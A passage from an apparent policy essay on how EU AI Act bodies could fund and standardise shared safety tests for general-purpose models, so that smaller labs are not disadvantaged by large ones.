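Public funding could prevent the largest labs from gaining control of a shared suite by paying for it. Paskov and colleagues propose an EU taskforce of independent researchers to write and update testing standards. They suggest placing it in one of two bodies that the AI Act created. One is a scientific panel already tasked with helping to develop methods for testing general-purpose models. The other is an advisory forum whose permanent members include CEN, one of the organisations behind JTC 21. The forum would connect the taskforce to other standards work, but the panel looks safer for entrants because large companies have advantages in European standards committees.

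The taskforce would set standards for tests, but someone else would still have to build and run them. If the AI Office let small signatories use the private tests it sought from contractors in 2025, the public would already have paid B. The office could keep the tests secret by running them itself and returning only the scores, as MLCommons does with its hidden prompts.

The AI Office would need more staff for this. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended copying UK AISI's higher pay and faster recruitment. Organisations currently spend money reproducing each other's test scores, so Abbas and colleagues propose something cheaper, a shared database of trusted results. A startup that fine-tuned an open model could then spend its money testing what the fine-tuning changed.

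Paskov and colleagues want tests to meet four criteria: accurate results under test conditions, results that carry over to the real world, results that others can reproduce, and portability. The final Code requires signatories to meet the first three. It recognises the advantages of sharing methods and infrastructure, and mentions public tools as one way to make results reproducible, but it doesn't require portability, which would do the most to lower a newcomer's adaptation costs. The chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, so the AI Office could consider adding portability in 2027.
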